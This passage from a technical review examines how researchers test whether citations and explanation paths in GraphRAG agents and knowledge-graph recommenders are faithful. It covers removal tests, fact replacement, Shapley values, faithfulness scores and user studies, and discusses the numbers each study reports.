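Terrenzi and colleagues ran this procedure on an agentic GraphRAG system. They took 30 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a benchmark whose questions need facts from more than one source, and built a graph from the paragraphs that come with them, including some meant to mislead. The graph has 1,815 entities and 1,692 relationships. The agent can search for an entity, list its neighbours, read the text attached to it, and submit an answer with citations. On average it visited 11.9 entities per question and cited 1.9. They dropped the five questions that the language model could answer without a graph, leaving 25.

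They also tested two stricter agents, whose rules are meant to prevent invented citations and citations chosen after the answer. The visited-only agent can't name entities in its answer that it hasn't visited. The evidence-first agent must submit evidence that passes a check before it can answer. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 25 and, in brackets, how many of the originally correct answers stayed correct. The fractions presumably come from averaging several random draws.

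| What the agent can use | Plain agent | Evidence-first agent | Visited-only agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | 19 | 20 | 18 |
| Cited entities removed | 9 (6) | 8 (7) | 10 (7) |
| Random removal of the same size | 21 (18) | 19 (16.3) | 20 (15.7) |
| Only the cited entities | 17 (14) | 7 (7) | 6 (5) |
| Whole graph, but text for cited entities only | 18 (18) | 15 (15) | 16 (15) |
| Visited but uncited entities removed | 17 (17) | 17 (15) | 15 (13) |

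Removing the cited entities reduced the plain agent's correct answers from 19 to 9, while random removal raised them to 21. The drop therefore was not just the result of an incomplete graph.

Random removal is a fairly lenient control, because entities close to the question probably matter more than others whether or not the agent cites them. The last row of the table shows a stricter control, which removes about ten entities per question that the agent visited but didn't cite. The plain agent still got 17 questions right. Removing two cited entities had a much larger effect than removing ten uncited ones, which is the best evidence in the study that the citations aren't arbitrary.

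The test shows that the question is hard to answer without the cited facts, but it doesn't establish that the original agent used them in the way its citations suggest. After each removal, a fresh agent starts again on the altered graph. If the original agent had guessed the answer and then looked up two supporting entities to cite, removing those entities would still leave the fresh agent without the facts it needed.

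Terrenzi and colleagues conclude that the cited entities are not sufficient to answer the questions. When given only the entities it had cited, the plain agent got 17 questions right, just two fewer than before. The case is much stronger for the two agents with extra rules, whose correct answers fell from 20 to 7 and from 18 to 6. Rules meant to make citations more trustworthy seem to have made them less sufficient for answering the questions.

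The cause of such a large drop in accuracy isn't clear. The stricter agents cited slightly fewer entities, 1.8 and 1.6 per question, but that hardly explains it. The rules themselves may have caused the drop. In a graph cut down to two entities, the visited-only agent can't visit a third, so it can't name it in an answer either. Most of the accuracy returned when the agents could see the whole graph but read text only for the cited entities. Terrenzi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the graph's structure guides the agent. They may be right, but accuracy would also recover if the agents simply needed more entities to visit.

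### How much 25 questions can settle

Every row of the table uses the same questions, so the useful numbers are the answers that flipped. If *b* answers went from right to wrong and *c* went from wrong to right, out of *n*, an approximate 95% interval for the change in accuracy is

(*c* − *b*)/*n* ± 1.96 · √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

Removing the plain agent's cited entities turned 13 right answers wrong and 3 wrong answers right, which lowered accuracy by 40 ± 27 percentage points. Keeping only the cited entities turned 5 right answers wrong and 3 wrong answers right, which lowered accuracy by 8 ± 22 points. Removing random entities raised accuracy by 8 ± 15 points. The last two intervals include zero, so neither shows a clear change.

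The 25 questions are therefore enough to show that removing the cited entities hurts performance, but not by how much. Whether the plain agent's citations are sufficient remains almost completely unclear. The citations of the evidence-first agent, one of the stricter agents, were not sufficient, since its score fell by between 32 and 72 points when only the cited entities were kept.

Some of the answer changes are also ordinary variation between runs. Removing the cited entities changed 76% of the plain agent's answers, compared with about 31% for random removal. The agent may explore differently each time it starts, so a few answers would probably change even with the graph intact. Running the agent several times on the intact graph would show how many.

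### Keeping the answer path and replacing the rest

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, avoids this problem by leaving out the agent, so the language model doesn't search for anything. Each of the 125 questions comes with a formal query that identifies the triples needed to reach the answer. The model receives those triples as text, along with true facts about nearby entities, up to a total of 50. Canedo tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Because Canedo removes the facts that the question needs, not the ones that the model cited, the results show whether models depend on the right evidence, but are less informative about whether their citations are faithful.

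One experiment on four of the models kept the answer path and replaced everything around it with triples from an unrelated question. The F1 score was 0.579 with the original surroundings and 0.583 with the irrelevant ones, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.019 to +0.031. The answer path averages 23 triples in these prompts, so the replacement changed only about half the text.

This flat result would mean little if the models already knew the answers or if the prompts never contained them. Some prompts did lack the answer. For the question of where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, a program had matched the wrong name, and the prompt contained triples about Alexander von Humboldt and the racing driver Jenson Button. But the score was just as flat for the 92 questions whose prompts contained the full answer, and nearly flat, at +0.015, for the 48 questions that the models had failed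 completely without a graph.

Removing all the triples around the answer path made no measurable difference either. On the 77 questions that all versions shared, F1 was 0.752 with the answer path alone and 0.730 with the full 50 triples. Without that restriction, F1 was 0.591 with the path alone and 0.737 with 25 triples, but the 25-triple set was easier because the program had skipped questions whose facts didn't fit the target size.

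So the answer path was about as good as the whole prompt, whereas the stricter agents in Terrenzi and colleagues' study failed when given only the entities they cited. The two results are compatible because a complete path of 23 triples is much more evidence than two entities, and because a model given the facts in its prompt doesn't have to find them.

Another experiment replaced all 50 triples, including the answer path. Under instructions that also allowed the models to use their own knowledge, F1 fell from 0.627 to 0.231. It was still 0.551 on questions that a model could already answer without a graph, but only 0.006 on the rest. Nearly all of the remaining performance came from parametric knowledge, so the average understates how much the other answers depended on the graph.

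Replacing the triples both removes the right facts and adds wrong ones, but the wrong facts can't have caused much of the drop in scores. With no facts at all, the models scored 0.299, only 0.068 more than with the wrong ones, and a difference in the instructions may account for part of that gap. GPT-5 did better with irrelevant facts (0.387) than with none (0.334).

Canedo also had the models quote the triples they used and measured the share that appeared in the prompt. The paper calls this "evidence faithfulness", but it is closer to graph validity, because a model that recalled the answer and then copied out a suitable triple would get a perfect score. As the surrounding context became irrelevant, the score fell from 0.914 to 0.888 while accuracy did not change. Asking for the evidence before the answer raised the score by 0.028 but lowered F1 by 0.021. The score is also sensitive to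 formatting. For graphs written in Cypher, a database query language, it rose from 0.686 to 0.839 after Canedo corrected how the program matched quotations to triples.

### A finding that came from the prompt

Canedo's paper retracts its early finding that the graph made models worse at harder questions. F1 was lower with the graph, by 0.082 on three-hop questions and 0.338 on four-hop ones, but the prompts also differed. The instruction to answer using only the provided facts appeared just in the runs with the graph.

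That instruction affected the results more than the graph did. With no facts in the prompt, F1 was 0.035 under the strict instructions and 0.299 under instructions that allowed the model to use its own knowledge. When runs with and without the graph both used the strict instructions, the graph raised F1 by 0.268 on three-hop questions and by 0.147 on four-hop questions. The four-hop gain is based on 12 questions and could be due to chance (p = 0.109).

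Removal tests must use the same prompt before and after the facts are removed. Even then, the choice of prompt affects the apparent result. After all 50 triples were swapped, models scored 0.005 with the strict instructions and 0.231 with the permissive ones. A tester using the strict prompt might conclude that the facts were necessary, when the model could answer some of the questions without them but was following an instruction not to.

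Scoring can mislead in the same way. Canedo tried to measure how the strict instruction affects F1 when the correct facts are present. The instruction seemed to lower F1 by 0.045, but seemed to raise it by 0.039 when a stricter program scored the same responses. Both results were statistically significant. Unlike the permissive prompt, the strict one asks for a fixed answer format, so the scores partly reflected how easily a program could find the answer in the text.

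### Explanations made by removing facts

If removing a fact shows how much it mattered, a system can use removals to build the explanation in the first place. Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, do this for GraphRAG. Their program retrieves part of a graph for a question and generates an answer, *a*<sub>0</sub>. It then removes one node or edge, *p*, generates a new answer, *a*<sub>p</sub>, and calculates

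importance(*p*) = 1 − sim(*a*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>p</sub>)

where sim is the similarity between the embeddings of the two answers. After doing this for every node or edge, it divides all the importance scores by the largest one. The explanation consists of the parts with the highest scores. This is a better starting point than asking the model for citations, because each score comes from an actual intervention.

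But similar sentences can give different answers. Suppose the original answer is "Ridley Scott directed both films." Without one triple, the model writes "Tony Scott directed both films", and without another, "Both are the work of the English director Ridley Scott." The first change makes the answer wrong and the second only rewords it, but the second could easily get the higher importance score. Dividing by the largest score also makes small effects look large. If the two highest raw scores are 0.02 and 0.01, which may reflect only rewording, they become 1 and 0.5. A model that ignored the graph would still get an explanation with a top score of 1.

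XGRAG's evaluation also relies on text similarity. It compares each part of the graph with the original answer and counts the most similar parts as the ones that mattered. For example, when the model is asked what Lucie and Mrs. Tiggy-Winkle set off to do, it answers that they set off to wash clothes, so the node "Clothes" counts as important. By this standard, XGRAG's node removals have an F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.54 for an older method that removes words from text. But "Clothes" would be just as similar to the answer if the model had memorized the story and didn't use the graph.

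Li and colleagues acknowledge that similarity may bias the evaluation, and suggest using human annotations or language models as judges. Those could improve the relevance labels, but removal methods aren't meant to find relevance. A more direct check would compare how often the answer becomes wrong after removing the highest-scoring parts all at once and after removing the same number of parts at random.

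### Recommenders

Few tests of this kind exist for recommenders that display paths. For example, researchers don't seem to have run the full procedure on PGPR or PEARLM, although deleting a displayed path and running the recommender again would take little compute.

Li, Sun and colleagues, a separate group from the one behind XGRAG, ran the closest test in *Attention Is Not the Only Choice* (2024). Their recommender uses attention weights to combine a set of paths for each user and item. They ran the trained recommender on only some of these paths and measured the squared difference between the new score and the original one. A small difference means that the chosen paths were nearly sufficient to reproduce the original score.

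| Paths kept | Musical instruments | Automotive | Toys and games | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.337 | 0.492 |
| Highest attention | 0.661 | 0.656 | 0.263 | 0.045 |
| Chosen by changing the paths' embeddings | 0.333 | 0.001 | 0.056 | 0.006 |
| Chosen by replacing entities in the paths | 0.261 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.0007 |

For automotive products, the paths with the most attention did no better than random ones, so showing them as the reason for a recommendation would have been misleading. On MovieLens, they did much better than random ones. Even with the same recommender design, then, whether attention identifies the paths that matter seems to depend on the data.

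The lower two rows come from methods that look for paths whose alteration lowers the item's score. They do far better at preserving the score, which is informative because the methods search for paths that influence the score, not paths that are sufficient to preserve it. However, the numbers of paths differ slightly. For musical instruments, the entity method kept 37 paths, while the random and attention methods kept 30. In a removal test on the automotive data, the paths found by the new methods also lowered the score the most. That result is less informative because the methods had picked those paths for that effect.

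In another test, the same group added an irrelevant path and found that attention didn't separate it from the real ones. They count this against attention as an explanation. But if the recommender used the irrelevant path, a faithful explanation should include it, so the test doesn't distinguish whether a path is sensible from whether it influenced the recommendation.

More work exists on removing items from a user's history. PRINCE, a method from Ghazimatin and colleagues that looks for the smallest set of user actions whose removal changes the top recommendation, also provides a removal test for paths. Its recommender scores items using a random walk that starts at the user, follows links and repeatedly jumps back to the user. Items that the walk reaches more often score higher, so every route to an item contributes to its score. For comparison, Ghazimatin and colleagues found the shortest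 path from the user to the recommended item, deleted its first link, which is one of the user's actions, and repeated this until the recommendation changed. This took an average of 5.0 deletions on Amazon data and 4.4 on data from Goodreads, a book site, while PRINCE's sets averaged 3.4 and 1.7 actions. Each deletion cut off every route through the same action, not just the shortest one. Any single path was therefore rarely necessary for the recommendation.

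One of their examples goes further. The system recommends a baby stroller to a user, and a path method explains that the user liked a men's hair paste, which another customer liked along with the stroller. PRINCE finds that removing a different action, the user's rating of a storage cubby for babies, is enough to replace the stroller with a Chromecast, a device for streaming video. The stroller stays ahead of any rival as long as

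Σ<sub>n</sub> *W*(*u*, *n*) · [*PPR*(*n*, stroller) − *PPR*(*n*, rival)] > 0

where *n* runs over the things the user has rated or reviewed, *W* is the weight of the user's link to each, and *PPR* is the score an item would get from a walk that started at *n*. Each action thus adds to the stroller's lead or subtracts from it. The shortest-path program removed the hair paste first and the cubby second, if it lists its deletions in order, and the stroller was still on top. Removing the cubby alone had put the Chromecast ahead. The hair paste must therefore have been subtracting from the stroller's lead over the Chromecast. The path through it exists in the graph and did contribute to the stroller's score, but it contributed more to the rival's.

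Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*, show that a recommendation can depend on many films in a user's history. They compared seven methods for finding films whose removal from that history pushes the top recommendation out of the top five. The recommender was trained on MovieLens-1M viewing records and doesn't use a knowledge graph. The average number of films removed ranged from about 10, with the ACCENT method, to about 21. At most 7% of the successful removals needed fewer than three films. A path that begins "because you watched *Alien*" cites only one film, which could influence a recommender like this even if removing it alone would almost never push the recommendation out of the top five.

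Other related methods don't test whether a displayed graph path is faithful. *Reinforced Path Reasoning for Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation* (2022) uses graph paths to search for changes in an item's attributes that would alter its recommendation. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) removes the places that a written explanation mentions and compares the effect with removing places it leaves out. That is the right comparison, and the results were consistent with faithfulness, but the explanations are free text rather than graph paths.

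Researchers who predict missing triples have come closer to a standard test. *Path-based Explanation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2024) measures how far a prediction's score falls when the explanatory paths are deleted, and how much it changes when only those paths remain. *RAW-Explainer* (2025) also scores predictions both ways, and separates explanations of the model from explanations of the fact. A graph pattern may be a good reason to believe a true triple even if the model didn't use that pattern to predict it.

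### Redundant paths, memory and damaged graphs

As with Ana's films, a removal test can miss a path's influence when other paths reach the same endpoint. Deleting all of those paths avoids this problem, but in a dense graph it soon removes too much. In Cattaneo and colleagues' four-hop questions, only 13% of the triples on the shortest paths are needed to answer the question, so deleting all of those paths would mostly remove other facts.

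Shapley values, which come from game theory, can give credit to redundant evidence that removal tests miss. They average what each piece of evidence adds over every order in which the pieces could be added. Suppose Ana's director path and her genre path would each be enough on its own to get *Blade Runner* recommended. A removal test gives each path zero credit, because removing either one alone changes nothing. With Shapley values, each path gets half the credit, because whichever is added first accounts for the whole recommendation. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point about systems in which several language models work together. If every model has an identical clone, removing one at a time suggests that none of them contributes anything.

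The equal split depends only on what each path could have done, so it doesn't reveal which path the program followed. Some versions reveal even less about what caused the answer. *MaxShapley* (2025) has a language model judge how well each source supports each point in an answer, and divides the credit according to those judgements. Because it measures support, it can give credit to a source that the system never used.

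Redundancy also affects which questions end up in a benchmark. Yuan and colleagues examined a benchmark that masks one part of a page at a time and filters out ambiguous cases. It kept 68% of the questions whose fact appeared once and 37% of those whose fact had a copy elsewhere. A removal test on the remaining questions will give clearer results than it would in practice.

A model can use its parametric knowledge to answer a question even after the tester removes the cited path. Terrenzi and colleagues dropped the questions that the model answered unaided. Canedo instead split the results by unaided performance, which keeps all the data and shows how large the effect is, but can miss partial knowledge. Canedo suggests testing with a private graph or facts from after the model's training.

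Replacing a fact can reveal more than removing it. In *GRACE*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built several versions of the graph for each of 4,028 multiple-choice questions. One question is about the currency of the country whose capital is Paris. The intact graph leads from Paris to France to the euro, and an altered version leads to the French franc instead. A model should switch to the franc if it reads the graph and keep the euro if it answers from memory. When a model consulted the graph for every question, it chose the right answer 61% of the time with the intact graph and the substituted answer 42% of the time with the altered one. The graph clearly influenced the model's answers, but the model followed it less often when it led to a substituted answer.

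Removing evidence can also leave traces that a model reacts to. Pham and colleagues made another version of each graph with a necessary link removed, so that the correct choice became "Insufficient information to answer". The model chose it about 55% of the time. But around 99% of these graphs contained the words "Unknown entity", so the model might have been responding to that label rather than to the missing link.

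Something similar may have happened to Terrenzi and colleagues' agents. In one experiment, the researchers left the visited but uncited entities in the graph and hid their text and descriptions. This did more harm than deleting the entities in three of the four systems tested, even though a hidden entity offers at least as much information as a deleted one. A version of GraphRAG without an agent got 14 answers right after deletion and 10 after hiding. Blank entities may have taken up room that useful ones would have filled.

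Random removal helps with this problem only if it does the same kind of damage, so the randomly chosen entities should have about as many links as the cited ones and be equally close to the question. Another remedy is to replace the removed facts with ordinary ones. Canedo kept the number of triples constant, and Li, Sun and colleagues replaced entities in a path with others of the same type from nearby in the graph. For *Blade Runner*, that might mean linking the film to a different director instead of to none. But the new fact is false and may itself change the output, so a tester would need to try several replacements.

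A tester who applies Lonardi and colleagues' method to an embedding-based recommender also has to retrain the model after each deletion. Distinguishing the effect of the missing triple from ordinary variation between training runs would take several runs with the triple and several without it, and few testers could do that much training for every path a recommender displays.

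## Scores and human ratings used in place of removal tests

Most papers on path explanations report a score that doesn't require deletions or retraining. Some scores come from a program that compares the path with the graph, the user's past purchases or a log of the system's steps. Others come from people or language models rating the explanation. Several of these scores are called "faithfulness" or "fidelity", but nearly all of them give the same result whether the system used the path or a second program found an identical one afterwards.

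### Whether the links exist

Balloccu and colleagues applied their path faithfulness rate, which measures graph validity, to PEARLM and to PLM, an earlier recommender that also generates paths with a language model. PLM's code was not public, so they rebuilt the system, and their version may differ from the original.

| Share of paths without an invented link | Films | Music |
|---|---|---|
| PLM, first link only | 0.58 | 0.65 |
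| PLM, first two links | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| PLM, all three links | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| PEARLM without its graph constraint, all three links | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Either system with the constraint, all three links | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first link connects the user to something they have watched or played, and it was wrong in 42% of PLM's film paths. Of the film paths still valid after two links, only about one in six had a valid third link, which leads to the recommended film. A typical error of this kind would be a triple in which Johnny Depp stars in *Interstellar*.

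The design guarantees the perfect scores in the last row. As with PEARLM, the constraint made little difference to PLM's recommendations. Its NDCG was 0.27 for films and 0.28 for music with or without the constraint, even though the share of valid film paths rose from 6% to 100%.

### Whether the paths resemble the user's history

The faithfulness score that Zhu and colleagues used for LOGER compares displayed paths with the user's past behaviour. For each of 50 users, they sampled about 1,000 paths from the user to products the user had already bought. They then counted how often each rule occurred, which gives a share *F*<sub>l</sub> for every rule *l*. The 20 paths that a recommender displays to the same user give a second set of shares, *Q*<sub>l</sub>. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two:

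*D*(*Q*, *F*) = ½ Σ<sub>l</sub> *Q*<sub>l</sub> log(*Q*<sub>l</sub> / *M*<sub>l</sub>) + ½ Σ<sub>l</sub> *F*<sub>l</sub> log(*F*<sub>l</sub> / *M*<sub>l</sub>), where *M*<sub>l</sub> = (*Q*<sub>l</sub> + *F*<sub>l</sub>) / 2

Identical shares give a score of 0, and with logarithms to base 2 the worst possible score is 1.

Suppose Ana has by now watched many films, and 80% of the paths in her history follow the director rule and 20% the genre rule. A recommender displays ten paths of each kind, so its shares are 50% and 50%, and *M* is 0.65 for the director rule and 0.35 for the genre rule. The first half of the formula comes to 0.034 and the second to 0.039, for a score of 0.07. That is a good match. Two other film services show what the score leaves out:

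| How the service chooses films | What it displays | Score |
|---|---|---|
| By genre alone | 20 genre paths | 0.61 |
| By number of plays this week | 16 director paths and 4 genre paths | 0 |

The first service always reports its real reason and gets a bad score. The second service runs a separate program that picks paths to match Ana's history, and it gets a perfect score even though no path influenced its choices. The formula does not take into account how the service chose the films.

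On Amazon's cell phone data, LOGER scored 0.47, KGAT 0.53 and PGPR 0.56. On groceries, the scores were 0.34, 0.39 and 0.42. LOGER's paths therefore resembled past purchases somewhat more than the other methods' paths did, as expected from its design.

Zhu and colleagues also compare the history with the weights that each system gives to its rules or paths. LOGER's lead is larger here (0.32 against 0.49 for PGPR on cell phones), but LOGER adjusts each rule's weight by how often the rule occurs in the history, so the test partly compares the history with itself. If all the unadjusted weights were equal, the adjusted ones would reproduce the history, and LOGER would score close to 0 regardless of its ranking formula.

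In a user study, Zhu and colleagues showed 20 people 50 paths to a customer's past purchases, followed by ten generated paths from each system. The participants ranked the systems by how consistent the new paths were with the old ones. LOGER had an average rank of 1.52 for cell phones, ahead of KGAT at 2.14 and PGPR at 2.52, and the order was the same for groceries. This is a useful check that the divergence formula agrees with human judgement about resemblance. But the rankings, like the formula, measure only how closely the new paths resemble the old ones, and the participants had no information about why any system had recommended a product.

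A path unlike anything in the user's history could still be a warning sign, because recommenders learn from past purchases. A match is much weaker evidence that the path is faithful. The men's hair paste in the PRINCE example came from the user's history, but it helped the baby stroller's rival more than it helped the stroller.

### Where the answer came from

The Knowledge-Grounded Rate, which Liu and colleagues introduce along with CCoR, comes closer to faithfulness because it draws on what the program did. Each answer gets a weight:

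- 1 if executing a query on the graph produced the answer
- 0.5 if the graph supplied partial results, such as a list of candidates, and the language model settled the answer from its own knowledge
- 0 if the language model answered without evidence from the graph

The rate is the average weight over all questions. A system that answers six of ten questions by query, two from candidates and two from memory has a rate of 0.7. Liu and colleagues multiply the rate by F1 to get a combined score, Faithful-F1. The results below are for ComplexWebQuestions, with GPT-4.1-mini as the language model in every system. PoG is an agent similar to Think-on-Graph that plans its route in advance and can correct itself.

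| System | F1 | Knowledge-Grounded Rate | Faithful-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone, reasoning step by step | 35.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Think-on-Graph | 41.2 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| PoG | 42.2 | 37.1 | 15.7 |
| CCoR | 57.8 | 69.1 | 39.9 |

The first row is the best argument for such a measure. The model without a graph has an F1 score only slightly lower than Think-on-Graph's, and F1 alone doesn't show that none of that model's answers came from the graph.

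The weight of 0.5 is arbitrary. It treats a system that picks every answer from a list of candidates as equal to one that runs a query for half its questions and guesses the rest. CCoR's rate of 69.1 could mean that anywhere from 38% to 69% of its answers came straight from a query. But CCoR would stay ahead of Think-on-Graph with any weight between 0 and 1, whatever mix of cases lies behind the published rates. PoG could overtake CCoR only if the weight were close to 1 and the two systems' mixes were very different.

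A bigger worry is how Liu and colleagues sorted the other systems' answers. CCoR's answers can be sorted from its log, because the three categories correspond to a completed search and its two fallbacks. Think-on-Graph's rate on WebQSP is 56.5, so at least 13% of its answers must have received full credit, even though its language model writes every final answer, including when the system has retrieved good paths, which would seem to limit it to half a point per question. The people who decided which answers deserved full credit had also designed the measure and built CCoR. It is easy to believe that CCoR is ahead, since Cattaneo and colleagues independently found that about a third of Think-on-Graph's correct answers weren't in the triples it had retrieved, but the size of the lead would be more convincing if another team had sorted the answers.

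Faithful-F1 is also flawed, because it multiplies two averages. Suppose a system answers 50 of 100 questions by query and 50 from memory. If all the query answers are right and all the memory answers are wrong, both averages are 50% and Faithful-F1 is 25%. The score is still 25% if the query answers are all wrong and the memory answers all right, even though no correct answer came from the graph. Multiplying the two figures for each question and then averaging would give 50% in the first case and 0% in the second.

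The rate also depends on the language model. On 500 ComplexWebQuestions questions with conditions attached, replacing GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-5.4-mini raised CCoR's rate from 61.9 to 77.3, while F1 rose only from 62.3 to 65.1. Most of the rise in Faithful-F1, from 38.6 to 50.3, therefore reflects more frequent use of the graph rather than better answers. On the full question set, removing the part of CCoR that checks conditions by query lowered the rate from 69.1 to 49.8 and F1 from 57.8 to 52.0.

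### Labels that a model puts on its own steps

A system without a log like CCoR's might have the language model report its sources. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *KG-TRACES*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write out its reasoning and tag each step as taken from the graph or inferred from its own knowledge. A second pair of tags marks whether a step contributed to the answer. If the tags were reliable, they would show readers which steps came from the graph and which contributed to the answer.

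To check the first pair, Wu and colleagues removed the tags from 300 outputs that contained both kinds of step, then had a judge model, GPT6-Sol, decide whether the paths given to the system supported each claim.

| Tag on the claim | Claims | Supported by the paths |
|---|---|---|
| From the graph | 1,745 | 1,414 (81.0%) |
| Inferred | 814 | 212 (26.0%) |

The tags are clearly informative, but more than a third of the unsupported claims (331 of 933) wrongly carried the graph tag. A warning would have been most useful for those claims.

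But even the supported claims aren't shown to be faithful. The judge checked only whether a fact appears in the paths, but a tag means that the model took the fact from them. The same model answered 76.6% of WebQSP questions correctly without paths and 87.1% with them, so it must often have known a fact that was also in its input. Wallat and colleagues likewise found that a citation can be correct without being faithful. A stronger test would change the fact in the paths and see whether the claim changes with it.

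The way the model learned to tag is a further reason for doubt. A larger model wrote the training examples, and its instructions included the question, the correct answer and some possibly useful paths. It was in effect justifying an answer it already had, and the labels for which steps had contributed were part of that justification. The smaller model learned to imitate those labels. When the paths came only from the graph, Wu and colleagues found that accuracy was about the same without the tags, and slightly higher on ComplexWebQuestions (68.1% against 65.6%). They conclude that the gains come from training on the reasoning, and that the tags serve to make sources explicit.

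### Recency, popularity and variety

Other scores measure whether a path has features that users like, regardless of how the system reasoned. *Reinforcement Recommendation Reasoning through Knowledge Graphs for Explanation Path Quality* (Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues, 2022) defines three such features for the paths that accompany a list of recommendations.

Recency concerns the past item in the path, such as Ana's viewing of *Alien*. A program sorts the user's interactions by date and smooths their timestamps *t*<sub>i</sub>:

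*r*<sub>i</sub> = (1 − β) *r*<sub>i−1</sub> + β *t*<sub>i</sub>, with β between 0 and 1

It then rescales the results to run from 0 to 1 for that user and averages them over the list. Popularity is calculated the same way but uses the number of links to the shared entity instead of the date, so a director with 20 films scores higher than one with two. Diversity is the number of different relations that end the paths, divided by the smaller of the number of explanations and the number of relation types in the graph. If the graph has ten relation types, and nine of ten explanations end with another viewer having watched the film while one ends with "directed", diversity is 0.2.

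These features came partly from a questionnaire. Of the participants, 64.6% preferred an explanation that mentioned something recent, and 6.8% preferred something older. They were more divided on popularity, with 40% wanting a well-known shared entity, 24.3% wanting an obscure one, and the rest indifferent. For diversity, 70% wanted varied explanations and 25.7% wanted similar ones.

Balloccu and colleagues then modified PGPR to favour such paths, both during training and by re-ranking the finished list. On MovieLens, recency rose from 0.43 to 0.92 while NDCG stayed at 0.33. In a separate run, they raised diversity from 0.13 to 0.56, and NDCG fell by 0.01. Raising recency also made the explanations repeat the same few films. The number of different past films cited, as a share of the explanations, fell from 0.80 to 0.46.

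Re-ranking has an odd consequence for faithfulness. The new ranking score is

(1 − α) · relevance + α · path quality

Suppose α is 0.2. *Gladiator* has a relevance of 0.9, and its path goes through a film Ana saw years ago, with a recency of 0.1. *Blade Runner* has a relevance of 0.8, and its path goes through a film she saw last week, with a recency of 0.9. *Gladiator* scores 0.74 and *Blade Runner* 0.82, so *Blade Runner* moves into first place because Ana saw the film in its path more recently. In the original PGPR, the path did not affect an item's rank once the item was on the shortlist. Here the date of Ana's viewing affects the rank, but the shared director does not, so the explanation "because Ridley Scott directed both" still gives the wrong reason for the film's position.

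The same group later tried to compare path recommenders on equal terms in *Knowledge is Power, Understanding is Impact* (Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues, 2023). They found seven relevant systems but could run only PGPR, CAFE and UCPR. Three of the other four had no available code, and the fourth depended on an online resource that had disappeared. Anyone running removal tests on published path recommenders would face the same obstacle.

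The fidelity score in this replication measures only the share of recommended items that come with a path. For lists of ten films, it was 1.00 for PGPR and CAFE and 0.61 for UCPR. For music, PGPR scored 0.98 with ten recommendations and 0.15 with a hundred. These figures matter to a company that wants an explanation beside every item, but a system that recommended the most popular items and then searched for paths to them could also reach 1.00. X-KGRank's placeholder edges guarantee that it always has a path to show.

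The quality scores did reveal differences between the systems. In a list of ten films, CAFE's explanations cited fewer than two different films from the user's history on average, while PGPR's cited more than eight. CAFE's explanations also used better-known shared entities, with a popularity score of 0.75 against 0.43 for PGPR. However, PGPR's popularity score on MovieLens was only 0.24 in the group's earlier study. The two studies prepared the data and the graph differently, which evidently affects the score a good deal, so it isn't safe to compare scores across papers.

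#### Do better paths come with better recommendations?

If a path shows why a system chose an item, one might hope that bad recommendations would come with visibly bad paths. *Path-Level Explainability in Knowledge Graph Recommenders* (Liu, 2026), a Delft master's thesis unrelated to CCoR, compares the explanations for correct and incorrect recommendations. The two groups differed most in agreement with users' reviews, meaning how far a path mentions the reasons reviewers gave, and less in recency, popularity and the other measures. Paths from PGPR and a related system, TPRec, agreed with the reviews more closely than those from the other types of recommender.

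Comparing a path with the customer's later review is a sensible way to test whether the path gives a good reason to buy something. A match doesn't show that the path produced the recommendation, because a person's taste influences both what they buy and what they write about it. A recommender could pick the right camera from purchase records alone, and a separate program could then find a path mentioning the battery life that the customer later praises.

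Liu points out that most evaluations average over the whole list of recommendations, which hides any difference between good and bad ones. The same objection applies to nearly every score described so far. A removal test that reported the two groups separately would be even more informative, since readers are least likely to question an unfaithful path when the recommendation beside it is correct.

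The thesis also changes which neighbouring facts RippleNet uses, favouring recent, popular or varied ones. The explanations improved on those measures, and accuracy barely changed. As with the modified PGPR, there seems to be considerable freedom to choose paths for their appeal without making the recommendations worse.

### What people and judge models rate

Human ratings measure whether an explanation makes sense to people better than formulas do. Before building PEARLM, Balloccu and colleagues ran a survey in which 164 participants rated film explanations on seven qualities, each on a scale from 1 to 3. The researchers warned about half of the participants that some explanations might contain errors. Of the seven qualities, transparency and trust are the most relevant here.

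| Explanation | Transparency, no warning | Trust, no warning | Transparency, warning | Trust, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Because you watched" another film | 1.66 | 1.67 | 1.98 | 1.65 |
| A similar user also watched that film | 1.94 | 1.86 | 2.04 | 1.72 |
| Accurate path | 2.29 | 2.08 | 2.16 | 1.72 |
| Path with errors | 2.00 | 1.51 | 1.98 | 1.39 |

Without a warning, participants found even the false paths more transparent than a plain "because you watched". Balloccu and colleagues suggest that the path format itself seems transparent to people. They also conclude that invented links damage trust, which the table supports: the false paths have the lowest trust scores in both groups. However, the researchers wrote the accurate paths by hand while PLM generated the false ones, so the two may have differed in more than accuracy.

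The accurate paths scored best on transparency in both groups, but they can't have been faithful, because no recommender had followed those handwritten paths to choose the films. The researchers gave each participant a randomly generated viewing history and drew the recommended films at random from a set of eight. A faithful explanation would have been something like "we picked this at random from our list", and participants seem unlikely to have given that a 2.29.

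The warning didn't make people better at finding errors. Among those without a warning, 33.3% correctly identified the errors in false paths and 10.7% reported errors in accurate ones. With a warning, the figures were 13.3% and 22.0%, so warned participants reported errors more often in accurate explanations than in false ones. If people struggle to detect a false fact about a film, which they could in principle look up, they are very unlikely to notice when the recommender didn't use a true one.

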